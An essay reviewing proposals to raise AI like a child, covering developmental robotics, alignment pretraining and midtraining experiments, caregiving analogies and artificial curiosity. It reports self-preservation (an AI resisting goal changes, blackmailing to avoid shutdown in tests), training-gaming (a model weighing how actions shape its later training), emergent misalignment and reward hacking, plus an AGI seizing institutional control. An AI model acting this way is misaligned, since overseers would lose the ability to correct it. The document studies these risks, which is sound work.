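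Byrnes would start by giving the AI a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which is close to the curiosity that developmental roboticists already build into their machines. He would not start with praise, because an AI that gets approval from a particular person will find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. The AI would come to admire people who share its delight in understanding, and then to take pride in being like them. Byrnes admits that this machine would have much of his own temperament and that he is probably biased in its favour. His favourite plan is to have an AGI of this sort investigate the dangers of advanced AI and report honestly to people. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

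### Building the drives first

Some researchers had already proposed supplying the missing machinery and then raising the AI. Seth Herd, a psychology and neuroscience researcher at the University of Colorado, was working on AI modelled on the brain's motivational system. *AI Researcher Seth Herd* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $98,400 for the project from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. So at least one safety funder was willing to pay for research close to developmental robotics.

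In 2017 David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly made a case for "neuromorphic" AGI, which would imitate the essential computations of human thought. Safety researchers usually warn against reasoning about AI as if it were human, but Jilk and his colleagues argued that such reasoning is appropriate and even necessary for a neuromorphic machine. They thought that basic drives toward social contact might be essential for intelligence to develop, and might also make the machine friendlier to people. These drives would come before language and concepts, as they do in infants, and people would then raise the machine in a caring family. Jilk and his colleagues accepted that upbringing depends on innate drives, and proposed to build those drives into the machine.

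*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) identifies familiarity as the approach's main attraction, since people know a lot about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training. It also objects that an approximate copy of a brain might be less safe than an exact one, because the copying could leave out whatever keeps people in check. Jilk and his colleagues answered that it will be hard to prove anything about the behaviour of any AGI. That is a fair reply to a demand for proof, but it doesn't show that an approximate copy would be safer than the alternatives.

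In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose that, because human values depend largely on brain circuits all mammals share, a learning program could start with those values as a rough first guess and refine them by observing people. The 2018 review points out that this would use what neuroscientists know while avoiding the dangers of an imperfect copy of the brain. However, the program would still have to care about the values it inferred, and a good description of human motives doesn't give a machine those motives.

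Jilk has continued to defend the original plan. His *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* calls for a machine built like a person throughout and "reared much like a human child". He thinks such a machine would see itself as continuous with humanity, but he says we can't know what goals it would have, any more than we know what our children will want as adults. He also expects it to be uncontrollable, and to take some control over human institutions to prevent nuclear war and other disasters. Most safety researchers would count that as a failure, even if the machine meant well.

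One reader asked him why such a machine would respond to its upbringing like a well-behaved child. Another worried that small errors in the copying might produce a nearly human but paranoid mind that could think millions of times faster than a person. Human groups can usually stop a member who becomes dangerous, partly because no member is that much more capable than the rest.

At least one of Jilk's co-authors has lost confidence in the plan. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, a 2025 forum post that is almost certainly by Herd, endorses much of the 2017 paper's logic but rejects its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he says he only half accepted at the time. He gives two reasons in a comment below the post. The first is that an AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. The second is that even an AGI with those instincts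 might behave badly, since people behave well largely because of the society around them and an AGI would be in a very different position. He points out that ordinary people with normal instincts have taken part in slavery and genocide, out of self-interest, convenient beliefs and fear of their neighbours.

The second reason is more serious because better neuroscience wouldn't remove it. Even if a machine had a perfect copy of human instincts, nobody would have observed how it behaves with enormous power. There is some historical evidence of how people behave with that much power, and little of it is encouraging.

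### Does this rule out developmental robotics?

The lever argument refutes the idea that upbringing alone would be enough. Turing came close to that idea when he compared the child's brain to a mostly blank notebook. But developmental roboticists abandoned this view long ago, and gave the iCub robot, for example, a built-in attraction to novelty. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* (2024) similarly combines training modelled on child development with brain-inspired hardware and a theory of how brains handle uncertainty.

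Most developmental roboticists already accept that a learner needs innate machinery, but their choice of drives is still open to criticism. An attraction to novelty gets a robot to explore a cup, but doesn't make it care about the cup's owner. A robot drawn to faces might learn more from people and still treat them only as interesting objects. Developmental roboticists have shown that built-in drives and experience can together produce skills, but Byrnes needs them to produce goodwill, which is harder to build and much harder to measure.

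The two sides had an early chance to discuss this in the comments below the 2008 essay. One reader mentioned developmental robotics as a field patiently working toward general intelligence from the bottom up, but the other commenters didn't discuss it.

### What a model learns from human text

Yudkowsky's picture of how people would build an AI has held up less well than the rest of his argument. In 2008 he asked whether programmers were really going to write, line by line, the code that makes a teenager sullen. Developers instead train a language model on text by people who have the inherited machinery behind such behaviour. To predict that text, the model has to learn how people respond to kindness, insults and betrayal, including how teenagers become sullen.

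Yudkowsky used grammar as an example of something children acquire because their brains are wired for it. Language models are a useful precedent because they have learned grammar without evolved wiring, though from far more language than any child hears. A reader commenting on *thought experiments provide a third anchor* goes further and calls the fear of anthropomorphising AI one of the community's traditional blind spots. He thinks comparing a thinking machine with people is justified, and notes that such comparisons led some researchers to predict the success of brain-inspired methods. This is a good reason to take the comparison seriously, but those methods succeeded in producing ability, and a machine can match people's abilities without sharing their motives.

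Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They repeat the argument about inherited machinery and add that a model can imitate a human trait without having it. For example, they write that an AI that imitates a drunk person "doesn't thereby become drunk".

The comparison works for drunkenness, which depends on alcohol in the blood, but not for every trait. A program that imitates correct addition, and gets new sums right, is adding. Kindness seems to fall somewhere in between. If a model treated people well in every situation, including when this was costly and nobody was watching, it would be kind in the sense that matters for safety, whether or not it felt anything. But an actor playing a drunk can stop when the play ends, and a model playing a kind character might stop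 too. No one can test every situation, and a capable model may recognise a test. The drunk example therefore explains why good behaviour under observation can't establish that a model is kind, but it doesn't prove that models lack kindness.

Herd's post falls between these two positions. He thinks agents built on language models are already more like people than older theories of AI allowed for, and will become more so once they can remember and keep learning. But he doubts that training a model to act well or to understand ethics will make it aligned, because people have innate mechanisms that create and preserve their concern for others, and he thinks no existing AI has them.

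The one piece of evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer about actual models is that ChatGPT has enthusiastically led mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis, when a good friend would have become worried. They take this as a sign that a model trained by modern methods ends up with values unlike ours. Yet the text ChatGPT learned from contains many examples of friends responding with worry. If it encouraged the delusions because raters had rewarded agreement, then at least part of the fault lay in its upbringing.

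## Can staged training and caregiving shape a model's values?

Training can change how a language model behaves in many situations, including some the training never covered. Researchers have had more trouble making the change last. In several recent experiments, good behaviour that a model learned early disappeared on realistic tasks or after a small amount of conflicting training.

Some proposals for raising a machine well are modeled on the stages of childhood, some on the early start of moral teaching, and others on the bond between parent and child.

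### Temporary goals

Nick Bostrom described a staged approach in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it motivational scaffolding. An AI early in its development can't yet represent an idea as complicated as human welfare, so its developers can't make that its goal. They could instead give it a simple goal they know how to specify and let it become more capable while pursuing it. Once the AI had a concept of human welfare, they would replace the simple goal with one that used the concept.

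The difficulty is that the AI may resist. Take a system whose only goal is to prove theorems, and whose developers plan to give it a different goal next month. If it accepts the change, it will prove 1,000 more theorems first. If it resists and succeeds, it will prove 50,000. With only a 10% chance of success, resisting is still worth

(0.1 × 50,000) + (0.9 × 1,000) = 5,900 theorems,

or nearly six times as many, provided that a failed attempt costs it nothing. The system judges the new goal by the standard of the old one, and almost any goal would give it the same reason to resist.

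The plan therefore needs a period when the AI is clever enough to understand the new goal but not to prevent the change. Bostrom suggested slowing the AI's development at that point, or holding back its ability to strategise while its other abilities grew. Developers could also make willingness to accept new goals part of the interim goal. That would help a great deal, but they would have to know how to specify that willingness, and the plan exists because they don't yet know how to specify complicated goals.

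Scaffolding in child development leaves the learner's goal in place. In the pyramid puzzle experiment by Wood, Bruner and Ross, the tutor withdrew help as the child's skill grew, but the child was still trying to build the same pyramid. Bostrom's developers would instead remove the goal once the system had the skill. A child has little reason to cling to help it no longer needs, whereas the theorem prover would lose its only goal. Parents who pay a child to read, hoping the child will come to enjoy it, are closer to what Bostrom had in mind. Even then, the child has to develop the new motive through reading, because the parents can't install it when they stop paying.

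Language models have partly removed the need for an interim goal while a system learns human concepts. A pretrained model has already learned from text what people mean by honesty or suffering before post-training gives it a consistent way of behaving. But a capable model could still resist retraining meant to change its goals.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

What a language model learns seems less separable than a goal in Bostrom's account, which developers could take out and replace. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that responds to programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects, about 20% of its answers were badly misaligned. Some proposed that AI should enslave people, and others gave dangerous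 advice. The original model gave almost no such answers.

The same code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the model had learned from the secrecy as well as the code. A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and that the examples strengthened its tendency to imitate one who would secretly harm a user.

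Such a model can be hard to repair. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites work in which further training restored good behaviour only in chat-like settings.

Training can also change a model's behaviour broadly for the better. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains held up when people tried to undermine them.

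These results support the idea that a model can acquire something like a character, but not that it does so as a child does. A teenager who learned to write sloppy code would not be expected to start recommending slavery, as the model did.

### Values from the first word

If pretraining supplies the characters, developers might do better to choose them at that stage. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They compare present methods, which add values after a model has acquired most of its abilities, to putting lipstick on a pig. They propose rewriting the pretraining text in four ways instead.

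Training text now comes from a vast number of authors, and Aydin and colleagues would present all of it through one narrator. Before the opening of *Moby Dick*, for example, the narrator would mention reading the book today. The narrator would learn facts through experiences, and might hear about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The narrator would take part in conversations as a pupil, friend or relative. Finally, developers would order the text from simple to complex instead of shuffling it. A model would read definitions of honesty first, then historical cases of corruption, and later the dilemmas that journalists and doctors face.

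Aydin and colleagues expect these changes to commit a model to its values from the first word of training. They think its skills would be harder to separate from its values because the same narrator would connect everything the model knew. They offer the proposal as "food for thought" and report no experiments.

One doubt is that the model would also learn to imitate other characters, such as Captain Ahab, even though the narrator would appear more often than anyone else. A model in pretraining learns to predict every line of a conversation, the grandfather's as well as the child's. Another doubt is that the model could learn the wrong lesson. In one of the sample conversations, the grandfather explains that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them, and the child agrees. A capable model could conclude that it needn't be kind to anyone who can't return the kindness.

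Someone or something would also have to rewrite trillions of words, and Aydin and colleagues suggest using existing language models. They consider these models' own values superficial, but argue that such a model behaves well as long as nobody is trying to trick it, so it could safely teach a student whose values would go deeper. This argument covers deliberate attacks, but not faults that the teacher has all the time. For example, a teacher that tends to flatter people might write thousands of scenes in which a good friend is a flatterer.

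### Experiments with what a model reads

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, was an early test of the general idea. The models were very small even for 2023, with about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In the most successful version, software scored passages of the pretraining text for problems such as toxic language and labelled each passage good or bad. The model learned to predict the text that followed each label, and people supplied the "good" label when they used it. It produced less toxic text than a model that was trained to avoid toxicity only after ordinary pretraining.

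Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether discussion of AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves badly in the documents given to one of these models and well in those given to the other.

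The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents.

| What the model read | Misaligned answers, situations in the documents | Misaligned answers, textbook situations |
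|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing examples of AI behaving badly. Tice and colleagues point out that the AI in the good examples often considers doing wrong and decides against it, while a model trained on almost no text about AI has no such examples to learn from.

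The advantage lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which does not fit easily with a simple analogy to good and bad upbringings. Training on good examples also did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

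Asking a model to choose between two options is a weak test of its character, because it measures what the model predicts an AI assistant would do. These models were also too limited to carry out a deception over many steps. Each kind of training was too expensive to repeat, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Does it matter when the lessons start?

Aydin and colleagues want values in the training text from the beginning, but the evidence for starting that early is mixed. Tice and colleagues tried adding the good examples only in the final 1% of the base model's training, with about a tenth as many synthetic documents. After post-training, that model gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout.

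In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing more systematically. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and harmful text with a special marker inserted. One model was trained on this material from the start. Two others were trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, before the safety material was added. A fourth was trained only on safe text throughout.

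When the models wrote in the usual way, those that started the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were generally the least likely to help with harmful requests. The base model that had read only safe text was the most likely to help. After further training on mathematics, which can weaken a model's refusals, the model that started the safety material at 20% best kept its refusals.

The best time to introduce the harmful-text marker changed when the researchers generated text differently. The model drafted several continuations at once, and a program discarded those that seemed most likely to lead to the marker. With this method, the model that had seen the marker from the start was usually the safest, probably because it had learned most reliably what the marker meant.

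Sam and colleagues compare the delayed start to children learning language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. They suggest that safety lessons may go deeper once a model understands the world, but they didn't test this explanation. The models that started later also saw less safety material, although the amount alone can't explain why a start in the middle did best. Developmental roboticists would expect the order of lessons to matter. However, the experiment measured refusals, not whether a model cared about anyone. It also changed when the safety lessons began without arranging all the text from simple to complex.

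### How well do the lessons last?

Developers can also add such documents between pretraining and post-training, in a stage called midtraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and programming problems, without any safety training.

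On the two-way questions, the copies differed in the expected direction, though by less than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AI and the copy trained on documents about bad AI behaved about equally well, and both behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, for instance on programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, the three copies were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment may have made alignment more prominent to the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

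Anthropic had better results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained the company's model, Claude, on stories about admirable AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. In fictional tests where Claude could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In other runs, similar improvements survived later reinforcement learning.

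They also compared ways of teaching. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma worked about as well as 85 million tokens of practice on dilemmas like those in the tests. Many parents similarly explain a rule as well as enforcing it, because a child who understands the reason can apply it in situations the parents never mentioned.

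Several differences might explain why Anthropic's gains lasted and OpenAI's didn't. Anthropic's documents described a particular character with the same name as the assistant in most of its later training. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. OpenAI used generic stories and deliberately left out the safety training that might have reinforced them.

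In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such lessons fail. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that favours the qualified crew that has had the least work that year. If one qualified crew charges 100 and has had ten voyages, while another charges 150 and has had two, the charter favours the second.

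Researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow a charter. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the practice stage with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

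This result has a reasonable explanation. The other 8,028 examples fitted both rules, so only the 164 could show which rule the job required, and they all favoured profit. A trainee who had read the company's code of conduct and then watched the manager ignore it 164 times might draw the same conclusion. The result is still a concern because real training data contains mistakes of this kind, and a developer who only talked to the model would not know that anything had changed.

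The model also did less well on rules it had read about but never practised. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the practice examples. Reading about the charter beforehand raised the model's success on those two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. Both models followed the practised clauses almost perfectly, even without the reading. Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once, and expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. Even so, their results count against the hope that a model will extend good principles to every situation its training leaves out.

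### Parents and their children's goals

None of these experiments gives the model any say in what it should value. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas* that an important part of intelligence is noticing when the world has changed and one's goals should change too. A chess program just pursues the goal someone gave it. People also can't simply tell a machine what they want, because they often don't know. Gopnik gives the example of someone who would rather be writing but can't stop scrolling through bad news.

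Gopnik argues that parents and other caregivers already deal with a version of the alignment problem. They pass on the values of earlier generations but also give children a protected place to experiment and come up with values of their own. A parent gets nothing in return from a helpless infant, so this relationship doesn't fit most theories of morality, which start with independent people who bargain with each other. Parents treat the child's interests as part of their own while helping the child become able to make decisions without them. Gopnik thinks that if autonomous machines ever exist, people will have to care for them in a similar way and help them create their own goals.

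There is a good reason to leave room for a machine's values to change. If parents in 1750 had managed to pass on all their values, many would have passed on an acceptance of slavery. A machine that permanently held its developers' 2026 values would presumably preserve some mistakes that later generations would regret.

A safety researcher would still worry about how such a machine might use its freedom. Unlike a child who rejects its parents' values, a very capable machine might be too powerful for anyone to stop. Children also have inherited drives that a machine may lack. Gopnik says caregivers "somehow" accomplish their task, and that the results have mostly served humanity, "at least, so far". Developers would need to know how caregivers do this before they could copy it.

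### Machines as mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed making AI the caregiver instead of the child. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested building AI with something like maternal instincts, so it would care about people even after it became much more intelligent than they are. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts.

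Hinton's proposal avoids one weakness of Gopnik's because it doesn't require people to supervise a machine that has outgrown them. Hinton also accepts that care has to come from a built-in drive. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing of the problem and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

Her objection points to a weakness in the comparison. A baby can get its mother to feed it at three in the morning, but has no influence over where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. A good mother overrides her child's wishes for the child's benefit. People living under a machine like this might be safe and well looked after but have no control over their future. A human mother also expects her child to grow up and make its own decisions, whereas the people in Hinton's comparison would fall further behind the machine as it improved.

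Maternal care is also selective. A mother may love all children to some extent, but she will usually put her own first. If a machine acquired this sort of attachment, much would depend on whom it became attached to.

### Attachment in simulated rats

A small simulation by roboticists happens to illustrate the problem. *A Marr-Inspired Framework for Raising “Good” Robots* (Hamburg, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for machines that people would raise to be helpful. It appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*, the developmental roboticists' own journal.

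The framework borrows three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: a system's goal, the procedure it uses to pursue that goal, and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. Hamburg and colleagues propose prosocial goals, such as helping and sharing. The procedure would be active inference, a theory of the brain in which an agent predicts what it will observe and acts to make its observations match its predictions. The machinery would be a robot body with chips modelled on neurons. As the machine developed, more complex social behaviour would build on simpler kinds.

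The simulation follows one rat through two stages of life. Young rats huddle together for warmth, and some researchers think this early contact prepares them to comfort each other as adults. The simulated pup meets members of two huddles, and contact with a huddle strengthens its bond with that group. Meanwhile, a signal representing heat production in the pup's body fat gradually falls. When it drops below a threshold, the program classifies the rat as an adult and switches its choices from huddling to comforting.

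The bonds then become the adult's expectations. If αᵢ is the strength of its bond with huddle i, the program sets

P(contented squeak from huddle i) = αᵢ

In active inference, such an expectation works as a preference, because the agent acts to bring about what it expects to observe. An adult with a strong bond to one huddle therefore tries harder to keep that huddle contented.

Hamburg and colleagues ran 100 trials of 400 steps each. The adult rats clearly favoured the huddle they had bonded with, and that huddle spent more time in comfort than the other. When the researchers removed the bonds, the rats comforted both huddles equally. In some trials, the pup failed to form a lasting preference, which the researchers liken to natural variation in social skills.

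In this result, early social experience shaped later helpfulness but didn't produce it. The researchers had already programmed the adult to expect that comforting others would make them happy, and they describe it as altruistic by default. Growing up in a huddle taught it to be selective about whom it helped. That might be desirable in a household robot, since a family would want it to put their own baby first, but it would be favouritism in a machine that made decisions for a whole city.

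Hamburg and colleagues emphasise that anyone can explain the rat's choices by looking at a single number, α. This is an advantage over a language model, whose reasons nobody can read that way. But the simulation is easy to explain largely because it is so simple. It included no robot, brain-like chip or human caregiver, so most of the framework remains untested.

They also describe a good robot as a domesticated one, and cite the hypothesis that humans became more cooperative by domesticating themselves. But domestication works through breeding, as it did with dogs. A developer who wanted to copy it would build many robots and keep the gentlest designs, rather than raise one robot kindly.

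### A pupil that thinks about its training

Staged training and caregiving assume that the learner won't plan around its own upbringing. A toddler praised for sharing a toy doesn't wonder how the praise will alter its brain. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of the safety laboratory Apollo Research found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned in routine tests that its present actions might become training data for later models. It considered, for example, that a bad action could be reinforced and become more common, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers hadn't tried to prompt such reasoning, and it appeared in tests that didn't mention training.

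Older children and adults can think in a similar way. Someone might refuse a first cigarette to avoid becoming a smoker. But people can reason like this only after the years when their parents influence them most, whereas a model can do it while its developers are still deciding what it should value.

In the examples Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Their best guess is that this habit came from trying to work out what would be rewarded during reinforcement learning. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended, so that nobody would change its goals. That would be a less visible form of the resistance Bostrom expected, and the developers might believe they had replaced the interim goal. Højmark and Newman want evaluators to look for this kind of reasoning throughout training, because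 testing only the finished model might be too late.

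## What could research on artificial curiosity offer alignment?

Artificial curiosity is a reward that leads a machine to seek things it can learn from. Research on it could help alignment researchers choose which questions to ask people and which tests to run on a model. Curiosity is much less promising as the goal of a powerful machine, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the things the machine studies.

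### How curiosity is computed

A curious robot has a program that predicts what its sensors will register after each action. If the robot turns its head left, for example, the program might predict that a ball will go out of view. The difference between the prediction and what the sensors then register is the prediction error.

The simplest curiosity reward is the prediction error itself, which sends the robot wherever its predictions are worst. The alternative is to reward learning progress:

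learning progress = earlier error − recent error

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed versions of both in 1991. The difference matters when a robot can choose among activities like these:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall (mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching static on a TV (random) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
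| Pushing a ball (learnable) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error will keep watching static on a television, because the static is random and the robot can't learn to predict it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. If the robot is instead rewarded for learning progress, it pushes a ball until it can predict where the ball will roll. Its error then stops falling, the reward drops to zero, and it moves on to something else.

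A robot can have the same problem without a TV. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warn that a robot that seeks prediction errors might keep running into a wall at speed because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of physics, but to predict it the robot would have to know every physical property of its own body and of the wall.

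Rewarding learning progress can fail too. Suppose a robot's error is 0.60 when it tries to grip a toy and 0.10 when it follows a light with its head. If its program compares the latest error with the one before, a switch from gripping to following looks like progress of 0.50, although the robot has learned nothing. A robot that looks only one step ahead may seek such switches, which a safety researcher would call reward hacking. To prevent this, Oudeyer and colleagues had the program sort the robot's experiences into groups of similar situations and track the errors in each group separately. Their robots usually chose the action whose group had shown the most recent progress, but sometimes acted at random to keep finding new possibilities.

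### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues started with a simulated robot on wheels that could make sounds of different pitches near a toy. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stay still, so its distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot soon concentrated on making the toy jump, the easiest effect to predict. It then turned to the sounds that kept the toy still, and rarely made the ones that moved it at random. It learned to predict its distance from the still toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that always acted at random. A robot that sought out its largest prediction errors wasted time on situations it could learn nothing from.

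They then put a real robot dog, Sony's AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. They called this the Playground Experiment. The dog couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg, and crouch to bite. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. It had no information about which actions worked on which toys.

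In the run they describe in detail, the dog acted at random at first, then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at empty air, and then hit out without looking at anything in particular. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys. Finally it learned to bite the toy that could be bitten and then to hit the other one, though nobody had programmed it to do either.

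Because each run took hours, the researchers built a simulation from the dog's recorded experiences and ran it 200 times. In 34% of the runs, the simulated dog first looked around, then went through a clumsy stage and then a successful one in both biting and hitting. It reached a period of regular, successful biting in every run and of successful hitting in 78%. The researchers compare this variation to differences among infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit.

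The experiment is good evidence that learning progress can order lessons from easy to hard without a teacher. Looking had two adjustable settings, biting three and hitting four, and the dog generally took up the three actions in that order. But there was little to learn on the mat, and the toys came to rest before each new action. The researchers had also chosen movements that could hardly hurt anyone, so the dog's curiosity didn't need to be safe.

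### Games without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested curiosity in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The researchers, from OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh, gave most of their agents no points for playing well. The reward was the error in predicting a compressed description of the next screen:

reward = (predicted description − actual description)²

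They also hid the end of each game from the agents, since even that would have been a hint. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that only tries to stay alive gets a high score.

Curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used the better of two ways of compressing the screen. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Losing a life sends a player back to the start of the game, which the agent can already predict, so a curious agent avoids dying. The researchers also suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so following curiosity often raises the score. In some games it doesn't, and a curious agent could do worse in those than one that pressed buttons at random.

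The researchers then tested the noisy TV problem in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last one. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the reward, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a TV and an action that switched it to a random channel, the curious agents learned far more slowly, though some still reached the reward consistently after long training.

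Some ideas had crossed between the fields. Burda and colleagues cite a review of intrinsic motivation by Oudeyer and Kaplan, a paper on what babies can teach AI researchers, and an overview by Schmidhuber published in the developmental roboticists' own journal. But machine learning had its own tradition of curiosity research. Oudeyer and colleagues had remarked in 2007 that Schmidhuber's early work used abstract problems rather than robots, and aimed at faster learning rather than development. Burda and colleagues knew of learning progress but chose prediction error because it was easy to run at a large scale. They asked for future work on a weakness that the roboticists had described and tried to fix eleven years earlier.

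### Curiosity in language models

A language model that trains on math problems tends to settle into a few ways of reasoning and repeat them. *Count Counts* (2025) gives the model extra reward for lines of reasoning it has seldom tried. *CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability. This could teach the model to write nonsense, so the method limits the bonus to a fraction of the reward for the answer itself. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) addresses a similar problem with a penalty that keeps a few very rare tokens from dominating the curiosity reward.

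In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, argue that methods like *CDE* shouldn't count as curiosity because their rewards measure how varied a model's output is, not whether it has learned anything about the world. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions as it goes, picks actions for what it expects to learn, and retains what it has learned. For example, a curious agent studying a new material would work out what each of its hypotheses predicts for each experiment, then run the experiment that best distinguishes the hypotheses, instead of testing them in any order.

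A few systems come close to this standard. *WorldLLM* (2025), which Oudeyer co-wrote, keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how an environment works and looks for events that they predict badly. Amayuelas and colleagues report that it worked best when rewarded for prediction error, and that rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate. Learning progress did better in *MAGELLAN* (2025), where a language-model agent estimated how fast it was improving at many goals described in words, using related goals to inform each estimate. By practising where it was improving most, the agent mastered all of the goals, though only in a controlled text environment.

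Other researchers use the word more loosely. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), "curiosity" means that an agent operating a phone looks up information when it is unsure how an unfamiliar app works. Language models may also differ from people in what they choose to learn, judging by the title of *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026).

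### Asking about unclear preferences

Training from human feedback takes a lot of people's time, so a learner should ask the questions that will teach it most. Christiano's team did something like this in 2017 by asking people to compare pairs of clips on which several versions of the reward network disagreed. But this method can run into a version of the noisy TV problem. If two clips are almost equally good, people will choose between them more or less at random, and a learner that asks about whatever it predicts worst may keep asking about them. A learner that tracked how much its predictions were improving would drop such pairs and turn to questions it was getting better at answering, such as how much mess a particular user will tolerate for the sake of speed.

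The evidence for this is indirect. Active learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing examples, commonly uses the strategy of going wherever predictions are worst. That strategy did badly in the simulation with the wheeled robot, but the robot was learning about a toy, which is much simpler than a person. Christiano's team also found that their own way of choosing pairs made results worse on some tasks, so questions that seem informative aren't always useful.

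A bigger problem is that unpredictable answers aren't always noise. People disagree about euthanasia, and one person's answer may depend on an illness in the family that isn't in the learner's data. The learner would register only that its prediction error wasn't falling, and would stop exploring a subject where it ought to be especially careful. A designer could reduce the danger by having the learner keep a list of the questions it had stopped exploring and treat them as unsettled.

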